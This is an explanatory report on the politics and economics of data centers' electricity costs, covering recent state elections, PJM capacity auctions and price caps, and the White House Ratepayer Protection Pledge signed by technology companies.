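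Republicans pointed to a three-year freeze in base rates that the commission had approved in July 2025. They argued that Democrats would close gas plants, raise bills with environmental mandates and make other customers subsidize poorer ones. Even with the freeze, the commission still had to decide in 2026 how Georgia Power would recover the costs of fuel and of repairs after Hurricane Helene, according to Grist's *In Georgia, power bills beat out party politics*. The company thought rates could still stay flat or fall.

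The two wins were Georgia Democrats' first in a statewide race for state office since 2006, but Republicans kept a 3–2 majority. In December 2025, before Johnson and Hubbard took their seats, the commission approved Georgia Power's plan to add 10,000 megawatts, mainly for data centers, at an estimated cost of $60 billion. Environmental groups argued that much of the expected demand might never appear. In February 2026 the commission voted 3–2 against reconsidering.

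### Did power bills decide the races?

Sherrill did worst among the voters who were most worried about electricity prices, the opposite of what one would expect if the issue had won her the election. The figures below are from an exit poll that Fox News (2025) conducted with other television networks and the Associated Press.

| New Jersey voters who | Share of all voters | Voted for Sherrill | Voted for Ciattarelli |
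|---|---|---|---|
| Called electricity costs a major problem | 58% | 48% | 51% |
| Called them a minor problem | 29% | 68% | 32% |
| Called them no problem | 12% | 67% | 32% |
| Called property taxes a major problem | 69% | 50% | 50% |
| Named taxes as the top issue | 35% | 37% | 62% |
| Named the economy as the top issue | 32% | 66% | 33% |
| Voted partly to oppose Trump | 41% | 97% | 2% |
| Said Trump was not a factor | 44% | 34% | 65% |

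Only about 1,400 people answered the electricity question, so the narrow split in the first row could be a tie. The split also doesn't prove that the freeze promise failed, because many of these voters probably blamed Murphy, and Sherrill might have lost them by more without it. But roughly 70% of her votes came from people who said they were voting partly against Trump, and an effect that large is hard to find for electricity.

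The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *Majority of Voters Cite Taxes or Affordability as New Jersey's Top Problems* (2025) reported that only 5% of likely voters surveyed in October named electric and utility costs as the state's most important problem, compared with 36% for taxes and 21% for affordability. Some of the 21% were surely thinking of their power bills. Clint Andrews, a Rutgers University researcher quoted in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Energy prices jolt Democratic victories* (2025), called the November vote "the affordability election" and said, "Electricity is a subset of that."

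Advocacy groups published more favorable surveys. Groundwork Collaborative's *NJ Exit Poll Interested Parties Memo* (2025) found that Sherrill's utility proposal made 55% of voters more likely to support her, and her child care proposal did the same for 57%. But people who have already chosen a candidate will often say they like her plans. Upswing Research & Strategy's *Rising Utility and Energy Costs Offer an Opportunity for Democrats* (2025), which Climate Power published, is more useful because voters gave their own impressions. Nearly six in ten in New Jersey said something positive about Sherrill's energy plan, and 42% in Virginia did so about Spanberger's. More than half of New Jersey voters, and 40% in Virginia, also ranked utilities among their two most worrying costs, though groceries worried more people in both states.

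The two states also moved by similar amounts. New Jersey's result was 8.5 points more Democratic than its 2024 presidential vote, according to Akashic's *New Jersey — 2025 governor election*, and Virginia's was 9 or 10 points more so. Yet Democrats had governed New Jersey while bills rose, whereas Virginia had a Republican governor. A shift against the president's party explains both results more simply. New Jersey's Morris County, described in WHYY's *Voters in Virginia and New Jersey send a message*, has repeatedly voted against the president's party. It backed Biden in 2020, while Trump was president, then Ciattarelli in 2021 and Trump in 2024, under Biden. In 2025, with Trump back in office, it chose Sherrill by about 2 points.

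The choice of Republican candidate explains little of the change in New Jersey, because Ciattarelli also ran in 2021, when he came within about 3 points of beating Murphy (Pluribus News, *Sherrill holds New Jersey governor's office for Democrats*, 2025). In 2025 he lost to Sherrill by 1.42 million votes to 1.90 million, according to the final count from New Jersey 101.5 (2025). Voters liked Sherrill better, with 56% viewing her favorably and 45% viewing him favorably, but turnout mattered more. About 3.3 million people voted, up from the 2.6 million that the New Jersey Globe's *Not even close* reports for 2021. Experts quoted in WHYY's *New Jersey election results 2025* (2025) linked the high turnout to discontent with Trump, the federal shutdown and cuts to food aid.

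Turnout in Virginia was 54%, slightly lower than in 2021. The state has many federal workers and contractors, and about six in ten voters said that the year's federal cuts had affected their family's finances, according to WHYY's *In Election 2025, the economy’s still the main thing* (2025). About half named the economy as the top issue. Electricity bills would have decided either governor's race only if they had moved more than 7% of all voters from the Republican to the Democrat. None of these surveys measured whether that happened, and the other explanations largely account for the results without it.

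The shift toward Democrats was roughly three times as large in Georgia as in New Jersey or Virginia. Trump carried Georgia by about 2 points in 2024, and Democrats won the commission seats by more than 25 points. They had received only 47% in the commission elections of 2018 and 2020, according to the Gulf Today column *This Georgia upset is the real preview of 2026* (2025). Tammy Greer, a political scientist at Georgia State University, told Grist that voters had cared more about power bills and data centers than about party. Echols, one of the defeated Republicans, said Democrats had done "a good job focusing everything on that power bill."

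Other Republicans made a serious argument that the result was a fluke. A lawsuit had delayed the commission elections until 2025, when no other statewide race was on the ballot. Atlanta and other cities were choosing local officials that day, which drew Democrats to the polls. Only 1.58 million people voted, 30% as many as in the presidential election.

Alicia Johnson could have beaten Echols in Georgia without any voter switching parties. She received about 38% as many votes as Kamala Harris had in the state in 2024, while Echols received about 22% as many as Trump. The same difference in turnout would be enough to flip Columbia County, near Augusta, which Trump won by 62% to 37% in 2024 and the Democrats carried in 2025. Counties that flipped are therefore weaker evidence that voters were persuaded than they seem.

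Some voters did change sides. Leila Meadows, a retired nurse in Milledgeville, told Skibell that she had voted for Trump three times and chose Johnson and Hubbard because they promised to lower her bills. Another Georgian told News From The States in 2026 that they planned to vote Democratic for the commission again and "most likely Republican for everything else." Anger about bills can also explain the turnout gap, if it brought Democrats out and kept unhappy Republicans at home. The networks' exit poll did not cover Georgia, so nobody can say how much vote switching and turnout each contributed. But bills probably accounted for a good part of the margin, because the election was about electricity prices and was for an office that sets them.

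Within two days of the elections, some Republicans wished their candidates had talked more about the cost of living, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republicans reckon with energy price backlash in election losses* (2025).

### Opinion when Trump spoke

Voters angry about their bills did not necessarily oppose data centers. In a Politico poll that Kliger cites, 37% supported new data center development, 28% opposed it and 36% were undecided. Many respondents saw new jobs as the main benefit. In another Politico poll, only 17% expected data centers to matter in that year's elections, compared with 30% among people living within a mile of one. However, 57% thought data centers would eventually become a campaign issue where they lived. A survey by Echelon Insights found stronger resistance.

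Local opposition derailed 20 data center projects, worth about $98 billion, between April and June 2025, more than in the previous two years, according to a count by the research firm 10a Labs cited in Virginia Business' *Trump seeks to quell data center rebellion* (2026). The large undecided group and the determined local opponents gave Trump a reason to act early. If people feared higher bills more than the buildings, a promise about bills might win over the undecided without slowing construction. Skibell cites a Politico poll in which slightly more Americans named Democrats than Republicans as the party most committed to reducing electricity prices.

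Both parties were divided over data center construction. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, wanted a federal moratorium on new AI data centers because of their uncontrolled growth and enormous demand for power. More than 230 groups had asked Congress for a similar halt in December 2025, citing water use as well as electricity bills. Moderate Democrats were reluctant to support a moratorium.

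Among Republicans, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had become a vocal critic of data centers and proposed a "bill of rights" to protect residents from their effects. Former representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia fell out with Trump partly over his support for the AI building boom. In conservative Oklahoma towns, activists circulated petitions to fire officials who had signed secrecy agreements with technology companies.

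Shapiro, a Democrat widely expected to run for president in 2028, continued to support new data centers in Pennsylvania but proposed safeguards for ratepayers and local resources and wanted the companies to supply their own power. His position was closer to Trump's pledge than to Sanders's moratorium, and closer to the pledge than DeSantis's position was.

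## The January 2026 intervention in the PJM power market

New Jersey's electricity bills jumped in June 2025, an increase that stemmed from the capacity auction PJM had held the previous July. The capacity price rose more than elevenfold between the auction for 2024/25 and the one for 2027/28. On January 16, 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM to change its rules and make data centers pay for new power plants. Trump announced the pledge five weeks later.

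### How the auction sets its price

PJM uses its forecast of peak demand and the reserve it wants to draw a demand curve, which shows the most it will pay for each quantity of capacity. That price is highest when supplies would be short and falls as the reserve grows. Plant owners offer their capacity at prices they choose, and customers can offer to cut their use in an emergency. PJM counts only the output it expects from each plant in an emergency, so a solar farm counts for much less than its maximum output. PJM ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive, and the point where they meet the demand curve sets a single price for everyone.

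When supply offers run out before they reach the demand curve, PJM sets the price where the curve meets the total quantity offered, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). If the shortage is large, that price is the cap, at the top of the curve. PJM's *Problem/Opportunity Statement* (2026) reports that in the December 2025 auction PJM bought nearly 100% of the supply on offer and still had too little.

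PJM is supposed to hold each auction three years before the June-to-May year it covers, which would give developers time to respond to a high price. But a dispute over the rules that began in 2016 delayed several auctions, and PJM has been catching up since. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, described this as "a constant state of triage" in FERC's *Docket No. ER26-1556-000*. The July 2024 auction covered a year that began only ten months later. Nobody can build a large gas plant in ten months, so the higher price mostly went to existing plants.

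### What a household pays

PJM charges utilities and other retail suppliers for their customers' share of demand in the hours when regional demand peaks. The suppliers recover the money through their rates. At a price of $333 per megawatt-day, a household responsible for 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) of that peak would pay 0.003 × $333 × 365, or about $365 a year. At the 2024/25 price, it would have paid about $32.

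| Year covered | Auction results | Price per megawatt-day | Yearly cost of 3 kilowatts | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | February 2023 | $28.92 | $32 | None |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | $296 | None |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 (cap) | $360 | None |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 (cap) | $365 | 6,600 MW |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | about $325 (cap) | $356 | 6,831 MW |

These prices applied to most of the region, but some customers paid more where power lines could not bring in enough electricity. The 2025/26 price was about $444 in Dominion's part of Virginia and $466 around Baltimore, where the same household would owe $511.

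The increase does not reach every household in full. New Jersey's three-year supply contracts, for example, spread it out. A utility that owns power plants also receives the capacity price for them, and its state commission can use that income to reduce customers' bills. Some utilities supply all their own capacity and stay out of the auction.

### How much did data centers add?

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed to data centers $23 billion of the cost of the three auctions for 2025/26 through 2027/28. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor attributed another $6.3 billion to them after the July 2026 auction. Together, these amounts are nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the four auctions.

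The monitor gets these figures by recalculating the auction with data center demand removed from the forecast and the plants' offers unchanged, then comparing the total cost with the real one. Suppose PJM buys 135,000 MW at $330 per MW-day, and without 12,000 MW of data center demand the price would have been $230. The annual cost would fall from $16.3 billion to $10.3 billion, so the monitor would attribute about $5.9 billion to data centers. Data centers would pay $1.4 billion of this for their own capacity, and other customers would pay the remaining $4.5 billion because the price rose by $100.

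So other customers did not bear all of the $23 billion, although critics of the industry often treat it that way. Under this method, data centers also get all the blame for a price that had several causes. Old plants had closed, and before the July 2024 auction PJM had lowered its estimate of how much power many plants could supply in an emergency. Removing 12,000 MW of any other demand would have reduced the price just as much. The case for singling out data centers is that theirs was the demand growing quickly.

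The monitor's latest figure is lower than the $7.7 billion average for the previous three auctions, even though demand from data centers had kept growing. One likely reason is the price cap, which limited how much new demand could raise prices.

### The Statement of Principles

Energy Secretary Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who lead the council that coordinates Trump's energy policy, the National Energy Dominance Council, presented the Statement of Principles at an office building next to the White House. CBS News' *Trump administration calls on tech companies to pay energy bill* reports that three governors signed it there: Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, and the Democrats Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania. The other ten governors had also signed. Youngkin had one day left in office and New Jersey's Phil Murphy had four, so their successors, Spanberger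 and Sherrill, inherited the agreement.

The governors had been pressing PJM for months. The National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* describes a June 2025 meeting of their staff, a request for two seats on PJM's board, and a conference in Philadelphia that September. Shapiro said he was glad the White House was "following Pennsylvania's lead."

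The signers' main request was an emergency auction by September 2026 that would offer new power plants a guaranteed price for 15 years. PJM's ordinary auction guarantees a price for only one year, which is little help to a developer who must borrow for a plant that will run for decades. According to the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction* (2026), the plan would lead to more than $15 billion of new plants. Divided by the 6,600 MW shortfall, that is about $2,300 per kilowatt, a realistic price for a new gas plant.

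Data centers would pay for these plants unless they had secured new capacity of their own or agreed to cut their use when power was short. PJM would bill the utilities and suppliers that served new data centers, and the governors would use their authority to have state commissions pass the bill on to the data centers. According to the Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026), data centers would owe the money "whether they show up and use the power or not," a take-or-pay arrangement. Under the principles, PJM would be the buyer, although some early accounts described technology companies bidding for the contracts.

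The signers also wanted PJM to extend its price cap for two more auctions, count new demand in its forecasts only when a customer had made a financial commitment, and finish studies of new plants' grid connections within 150 days. The governors' association cites a finding that projects that opened in 2025 had spent an average of more than eight years getting connected.

Burgum promised new power "without charging its citizens a cent." That could be true only of the new plants, since households would still pay the ordinary capacity price. The administration also claimed that PJM had "forced" nearly 17,000 MW of reliable plants to close during the Biden years. Plant owners, not PJM, decide whether to close plants. They do so sometimes because of state or federal rules and often because the plants lose money, and a capacity price of $28.92 gave them little reason to keep plants open. Elsewhere,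 the administration's fact sheet lists those closures as occurring from 2020 to 2025, which includes parts of both Trump terms.

### PJM's response

PJM could legally have ignored the document. It is an independent company operating under a FERC-approved tariff that neither a cabinet secretary nor a governor can change. Gravel2Gavel's *Trump Administration and Mid-Atlantic Region Governors Announce Emergency Reliability Action*, an article from the law firm Pillsbury, explains that only a FERC order could make the requests binding. PJM's existing rules also allowed an emergency purchase only after three consecutive auctions had fallen short, and only one had done so at that point.

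PJM's board published its own plan the same day, after months of discussion with its members and the states. Behr (2026), in *White House, states plunge into power market politics*, described PJM as pushing back without directly addressing the coalition's proposal. But the two plans had much in common. Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026) shows that the board also ordered an emergency purchase, better forecasts and faster studies for plants that data centers brought with them. The board went further than the signers in wanting some new data centers to cut their power use or run backup generators for a limited number of hours a year.

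The clearest disagreement was over the price cap. The board worried that a cap would hide the true price of capacity and discourage new plants, and it asked PJM's members for their views. On February 12 it decided to seek an extension of the cap. PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026) cites support from the White House and the governors. The statement therefore probably influenced the cap more than the emergency purchase, which the board had ordered on the day the statement came out.

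### Shapiro's price cap

The cap grew out of a complaint that Shapiro filed against PJM at FERC in December 2024. He argued that PJM's auction rules would cost customers billions of dollars for nothing. Shapiro and PJM settled the next month, and in April 2025 FERC approved a cap of about $325, down from about $500, for two auctions. PJM also got a floor of about $175. Shapiro agreed to sign the January 2026 statement only if it included an extension of the cap, according to *Governor Shapiro Secures Federal Support to Extend PJM Price Cap*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office. FERC approved the extension on April 28, 2026.

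Shapiro's office credits the cap with saving customers $8.3 billion in the July 2025 auction and $9.9 billion that December. The first figure looks much too high. PJM calculated that the price without a cap would have been about $389 in July and $530 in December. PJM bought about 134,000 MW each time, so the cap saved roughly $2.9 billion in July and $9.6 billion in December. The July savings would have reached $8.3 billion only if the price had risen to the old cap.

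Without the extension, the July 2026 price would probably have reached its maximum of $555, because supply fell so far short. The cap saved customers about $11.6 billion on the 138,318 MW that PJM (2026) bought. The household with 3 kilowatts saves $252 a year. No other part of the January plan could lower bills so soon, because the new plants would take years to build.

Supporters of the cap argue that a higher price would mostly enrich the owners of existing plants, because developers cannot build new ones in time. American Municipal Power, which supplies city-owned utilities, told PJM (2026) that the market would likely keep attracting too little investment for at least two more auctions. Exelon also welcomed the extension. It owns power lines but no large power plants, so it does not lose income when the capacity price is low.

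Opponents see the cap as one reason for the shortage. A higher price could lead owners to keep old plants open and factories to use less power at peak times, and both can happen quickly. The Buckeye Institute (2026), a free-market group in Ohio, and several allies objected that a uniform cap and floor spread the cost of capacity across the region, at the expense of states with plenty of power plants. The floor could also hurt customers if supplies recovered, since $175 is six times the 2024/25 price.

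Rosner voted for the extension but warned that without other reforms it would "only make the situation in PJM more challenging." *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) quotes Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, who warned of "an intervention doom loop" after the July 2026 auction. In such a loop, each attempt to hold down prices discourages investment and so creates the need for another intervention. A cap is easier to defend for a year or two than as a permanent rule, because over a longer period developers could respond to a higher price. PJM scheduled the last auction under the cap, for 2029/30, to close on December 15, 2026.

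### The emergency purchase

PJM originally planned the purchase for 2027. In May 2026 it moved the date up to September because of the risk of a shortage, according to *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September* (Acharya, 2026). The July auction then fell 6,831 MW short, and PJM made that amount its initial target.

PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) describes contracts of up to 15 years for new plants that open by June 2032. Each plant would offer capacity at its own price, and PJM would rank the offers by how soon the plant could start, then by price. The average price could not exceed $555. The plants would also sell their capacity in the ordinary auctions. If a plant's contract price was $500 and the auction price was $325, customers would pay the plant the $175 difference. If the auction price rose to $600, the plant would give back $100. An owner whose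 plant opened late would pay a penalty of 20% of the contract price.

If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at $555 while the auction price stayed at $325, the contracts would add about $573 million a year. If every customer in the region shared that cost, the household with 3 kilowatts would pay about $11 a year, compared with $356 for ordinary capacity. But PJM would divide the cost according to growth in demand, so households in an area with fast-growing demand could pay much more unless their state protected them.

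That protection was the plan's weak point. Under the July design, if nobody assigned the cost to data centers, PJM would charge all customers in the area, including households. PJM acknowledged that its plan depended on the states (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

On September 29, the day before bidding was to open, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* lists three unresolved issues: how to divide the cost, how much collateral suppliers must post, and what a utility owes if it leaves PJM. FERC encouraged PJM to file a better version. PJM postponed the auction, and FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess," Howland reported.

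PJM filed an amended version of its backstop proposal on October 29. The proposal would now divide the cost according to growth in demand from large loads alone, and utilities would have to report how much of that growth was firm. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives a new timetable, with bids in March 2027 and results on May 10. PJM will also recalculate the target, which could shrink to a tenth of its original size because utilities have cut their forecasts.

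By early December 2026, more than two months after the deadline in the January statement, PJM had signed no 15-year contracts through the emergency purchase. Since the summer, it had also been introducing developers of new plants to data center companies so that they could sign private contracts. Each megawatt in those contracts reduces the amount PJM has to buy.

### Should data centers pay directly?

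Charging data centers for the new plants follows the usual rule that customers should pay the costs they cause. It also gives them a reason to bring their own supply or cut their use at peak times, because either would spare them the charge. It could also make utilities' forecasts more accurate. A utility that reports a speculative data center to PJM currently raises the capacity price for the whole region. Under the proposal, it would also take on a larger share of the 15-year contracts, so it would have good reason to leave out projects that might never open.

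However, data centers did not cause the whole shortage. By the administration's count, the region lost 17,000 MW of power plants in six years, more than twice the shortfall in either auction. A data center that opened in 2025 uses the same scarce capacity as one that opens in 2027, but only the newer one would count toward the growth that determines the charge. Federal law forbids undue discrimination between customers, so PJM has to show that the newer one costs more to serve.

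FERC has already rejected a PJM plan to treat new data centers differently by curtailing those without matching new generation. But it let PJM define large loads and keep a registry of them, which should make it easier to identify who is adding demand. The emergency purchase is on firmer legal ground because PJM would bill utilities and suppliers, which FERC can regulate, and leave retail charges to the states. However, data centers could then pay the full cost in one state while households paid part of it in another.

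### From PJM's market to a national pledge

In his speech, Trump kept the plan's most popular idea, that technology companies should pay for the power plants they need. Microsoft had promised to cover its own electricity costs the same week the governors signed. Trump left out the price cap, the part of the plan that saved households the most money. Under the PJM plan, companies could pay a charge while someone else built the plant, but Trump told Congress that they would build their own.

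The pledge covers only the companies that signed it, while a rule in PJM's tariff would also cover the many developers that did not. Under such a rule, a supplier that failed to pay could lose its collateral. But the pledge applies in places where PJM has no authority, such as Georgia and Texas, and it can cover power lines as well as plants. It was also much quicker, since the emergency auction was still waiting for FERC's approval more than ten months after the governors had asked for the auction.

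The administration now presents the pledge and the PJM intervention as parts of one policy. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), issued that October, urged PJM to let large customers "build, bring, or buy" their capacity, the phrase the White House had used for the pledge in February. A company that keeps the pledge by paying for a new plant in the region would directly reduce the capacity PJM has to buy. But PJM's proposed rules would not count a contract with an existing plant toward the target.

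## From company promises to a signed text

On January 12, 2026, four days before the PJM governors signed their statement, Trump wrote on Truth Social that technology companies must "pay their own way" when they build data centers. In the same post, which Quartz quotes at length, he wrote that he never wanted Americans to pay higher electricity bills because of data centers. He said Microsoft would be the first company to make "major changes," but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Tech Giants Must Bear Cost of Data Center Electricity* (2026) noted that he did not specify them. Over the next seven weeks, his demand became a company plan, a draft agreement, a passage in a speech and finally a text that seven companies signed. The signed text is stricter about unused power than the draft was, but looser about who builds the power plants than the speech was.

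### The promises before the speech

Microsoft announced its plan the next day, hours after Trump's post (Plautz, 2026, *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*). Besides asking regulators to charge it the full cost of its electricity, the company promised to sign contracts for power early and to pay for the lines and substations it needed. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft called it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" to ask the public to help pay for AI's electricity when technology companies were so profitable. It was responding to an argument by some people that the public should contribute because AI would benefit everyone.

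The plan went beyond electricity. Microsoft promised to replace more water than it used, publish water figures for each of its data center regions, train local workers and stop accepting local tax breaks. But it made these commitments to places where it builds, owns and operates data centers, which leaves out buildings it rents.

Microsoft cited an International Energy Agency estimate that American data centers would use more than three times as much electricity by 2035. Trump may have had this estimate in mind when he told the companies on March 4 that the country's total energy demand would more than triple by then.

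Google's head of energy policy, Marsden Hanna, made similar promises at a Washington conference on February 9, saying the company would pay for grid improvements and develop on-site power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Panel* (2026). Google was already working on such arrangements. In *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, Corio (2026) describes an electricity rate Google proposed in 2024 and a framework from early 2025 under which large customers guarantee funding for the power plants and lines they need. Perkins Coie also lists a community plan that OpenAI published on January 20.

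Anthropic went further than the others on February 11. It promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the share that a utility would normally pass on to other customers. It also promised to bring new power plants online to match its demand. Until those plants opened, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its data centers had raised market prices, and would cover the increase.

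That last promise could be expensive. Suppose a data center raises the market price by $1 per MWh in a region where other customers buy 100 million MWh a year. Anthropic would owe them $100 million a year on top of its own electricity bill. The companies involved could easily dispute the estimate, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data center. Anthropic's commitments covered data centers it develops with partners, and it was still "exploring" what to do about computing capacity it leases.

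The companies had commercial reasons to be generous. *Trump says he’ll make tech firms pay for power. They’d love to* (Ma and Tang, 2026) reported that the companies had been trying to secure electricity from every source they could find.

### From the draft to the final text

By early February the administration had drafted a voluntary compact for the industry. POLITICO obtained a copy, and Cai, Plautz and Bikales (2026) described its terms in *White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes*. A White House official told them the draft was "outdated and no longer accurate" but did not say which parts had changed. Plautz (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* that Anthropic's promise, made the same week, resembled the draft compact.

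The table compares Microsoft's plan with the three versions that came from the White House.

| Subject | Microsoft's plan, January 13 | Draft compact, early February | Trump's speech, February 24 | Signed text, March 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New power supply | Contract early and add supply when needed | Pay 100% of the cost of new generation | Companies build their own plants | "Build, bring, or buy" new supply |
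| Power lines | Pay for upgrades its data centers need | Pay for upgrades needed to connect new data centers | Not mentioned | Pay for all new upgrades their data centers require |
| Power reserved but not used | Not mentioned | Long-term contracts to protect other customers | Not mentioned | Pay whether or not they use it |
| Leased data centers | Not covered | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
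| Water | Replace more than it uses | No harm to local supplies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Noise and traffic | Not among its five main commitments | Follow best practices | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Cutting power use in shortages | Not mentioned | Yes, voluntarily | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Backup generators | Not mentioned | Use noncritical ones in emergencies | Not mentioned | Offer them "whenever possible" |
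| Faster grid connections | Lobby for them | Federal government supports them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The signed text omits leased data centers, water, noise, voluntary power cuts and federal help with grid connections. Nobody has publicly explained why. The companies may have bargained some of these terms away, or officials may have dropped them to keep the pledge focused on electricity bills.

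The omission of leased data centers could matter a great deal, because technology companies rent much of their computing capacity. The signers promise to pay for "their data centers," which could include buildings they rent. But the building's owner may sign the contract with the utility, and no independent developer signed the pledge in March. The draft explicitly covered rented capacity by including what companies "lease or operate."

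Dropping the voluntary cuts removed what might have been the quickest help for other ratepayers. The promise about backup generators partly replaces it.

The companies lost little when the promise of faster connections disappeared, because Energy Secretary Wright had already asked FERC for them.

In other respects, the companies accepted more than the draft had asked. They agreed to pay for power they do not use, whereas the draft had called only for long-term contracts. They also agreed to help pay for network upgrades beyond the equipment that connects a data center to the network.

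The change from "build" to "build, bring, or buy" is the largest departure from Trump's speech. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Announces Data Center ‘Rate Payer Protection Pledge’ at SOTU* (2026) still describes the pledge as an obligation to supply on-site energy. Trump continued to describe it that way on March 4, when he said the companies were "not going to be taking from the grid," which they had not promised. The looser wording may be no worse for households, because a company that buys through the local utility can help pay for the existing grid.

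### The five commitments

Executives from the seven companies signed copies of the pledge at a White House ceremony. Trump remarked that data centers needed "PR help" and insisted that they were not raising electricity prices, then added that "for the areas where it did happen, it won't happen anymore." In *Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a Pinky Swear*, the left-leaning Center for Economic and Policy Research mocked the contradiction.

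The text published by the White House, the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, is about a page long. In the preamble, Trump calls on the companies to pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure "no matter what," but the commitments that follow are less absolute.

**New power supply.** The companies promise to obtain enough new generation to meet their new demand and to pay the full cost of that generation. This addresses the cost of power plants and, if the plants open in time, the rise in energy and capacity prices that data centers cause. The plants must be "new or otherwise additive," but the text does not define "additive." Perkins Coie thinks that restarted nuclear plants and existing contracts with plants still under construction might qualify. A restarted plant, such as the one in Iowa that Google is helping to revive, adds power the grid would otherwise lack, but a contract with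 a plant already under construction may add none if the plant would have opened anyway.

The text also does not require the new plant to be in the same region as the data center or to run at the same hours. A 500 MW data center that runs constantly uses about 4.4 million MWh a year. A company could match that total with 2,000 MW of solar panels that averaged a quarter of their maximum output. On a winter evening the panels would produce nothing, and the region would still need 500 MW from other plants. The company would have kept its promise over the year, but other customers would pay a higher capacity price.

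The companies also promise to add supply for the public "where possible," which leaves them to judge what is possible. This promise is the main basis for Trump's prediction that bills will fall.

The companies promise to pay for all the new power delivery equipment their data centers require, "including adequate network upgrade costs." This covers substations, local lines, and at least part of the cost of strengthening the wider network. The word "adequate" is puzzling in a promise to pay for everything. It may reflect how hard it is to decide how much of a regional line one customer has made necessary. The summary on a later White House page, also titled *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, omits the word.

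The companies promise to "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and state governments, and to pay those rates whether they use the electricity or not. This addresses the cost of equipment built for a data center that closes early or never opens. But the pledge doesn't commit the companies to accept any particular result, and it sets no minimum payment, contract length or collateral. Some utilities require large customers to pay for 80% to 85% of the power they reserve, according to E&E News' *Why the tab for powering data centers will keep rising*. A company that agreed to such a rate and paid it would have kept the pledge, but other customers could still have to cover up to a fifth of the cost.

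**Local jobs.** The companies pledge to hire and train people where they build. This won't lower anyone's electricity bill, but it may make a data center more welcome. At the signing, Meta announced a four-week course in Ohio for fiber technicians, with a guaranteed job at the end. Google said it would train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 apprentices, according to the transcript published by Senate Democrats.

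**Backup power.** The companies will coordinate with grid operators and offer their backup generators during shortages "whenever possible." This addresses the risk of blackouts and could also save money by reducing the number of plants a region must keep in reserve, but planners can count only on generators that are certain to run. Many of the generators burn diesel. Northern Virginia's data centers alone have as many as 10,000 gas turbines and diesel generators, according to a local campaigner cited in *Trump and Big Tech's PR Campaign for Data Centers is Too Little* (Ruddock, 2026).

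Anthropic had offered to compensate customers if market prices rose anyway, but none of the five commitments includes such an agreement. *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reported on the day of the signing that, partly for this reason, energy experts told POLITICO the pledge was unlikely to protect consumers from every price increase data centers cause.

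### Who could enforce it?

At the same ceremony, Trump signed a proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In it, he declared that the commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States" and recorded that seven companies had accepted them. He also stated that the companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs, which goes further than the pledge they signed. In the pledge, they agree to "protect" consumers from such increases and list the steps they will take.

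Neither document creates a penalty, a reporting requirement or a deadline, and neither assigns an agency to check compliance. The proclamation does not order anyone to do anything. Perkins Coie concluded that the main means of enforcement were "reputational and political." At the signing, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Trump that the companies were "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people."

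Lena Moffitt, who directs the environmental group Evergreen Action, told Boak and Daly that ratepayers had no way to verify whether companies kept their promises. CEPR wanted audits of the companies' energy use, fines for breaking the pledge and public reports. Any of these would have made the pledge more credible, and audits and reports would also have helped companies that kept their word prove it.

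Peskoe had pointed out that even a company that wants to comply needs the consent of utilities and state commissions. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, found that by July only parts of the pledge had become binding, and only in some states. In November 2025, Virginia's commission approved a separate rate class for customers of 25 MW or more, on the terms Dominion had proposed. Ohio requires large customers to pay up-front costs and reimburse the utility for everything it builds for them. Texas made data centers pay the up-front cost of connecting but rejected a requirement for separate rates. California had only ordered its commission to study whether costs were shifting.

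On its later page about the pledge, the White House acknowledges doubts about enforcement but replies that state regulators, utilities and developers, whose consent matters, have now made commitments too. These commitments help if a utility would otherwise have resisted, but they are also voluntary. In the July version of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, governors promised to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions," but governors do not usually approve rates.

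Congress could give some of the commitments legal force. The House passed a bill in September 2026 to limit cost shifts from data centers. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" changes already under way in the states and thought the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the midterm elections (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

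### The case for a public promise

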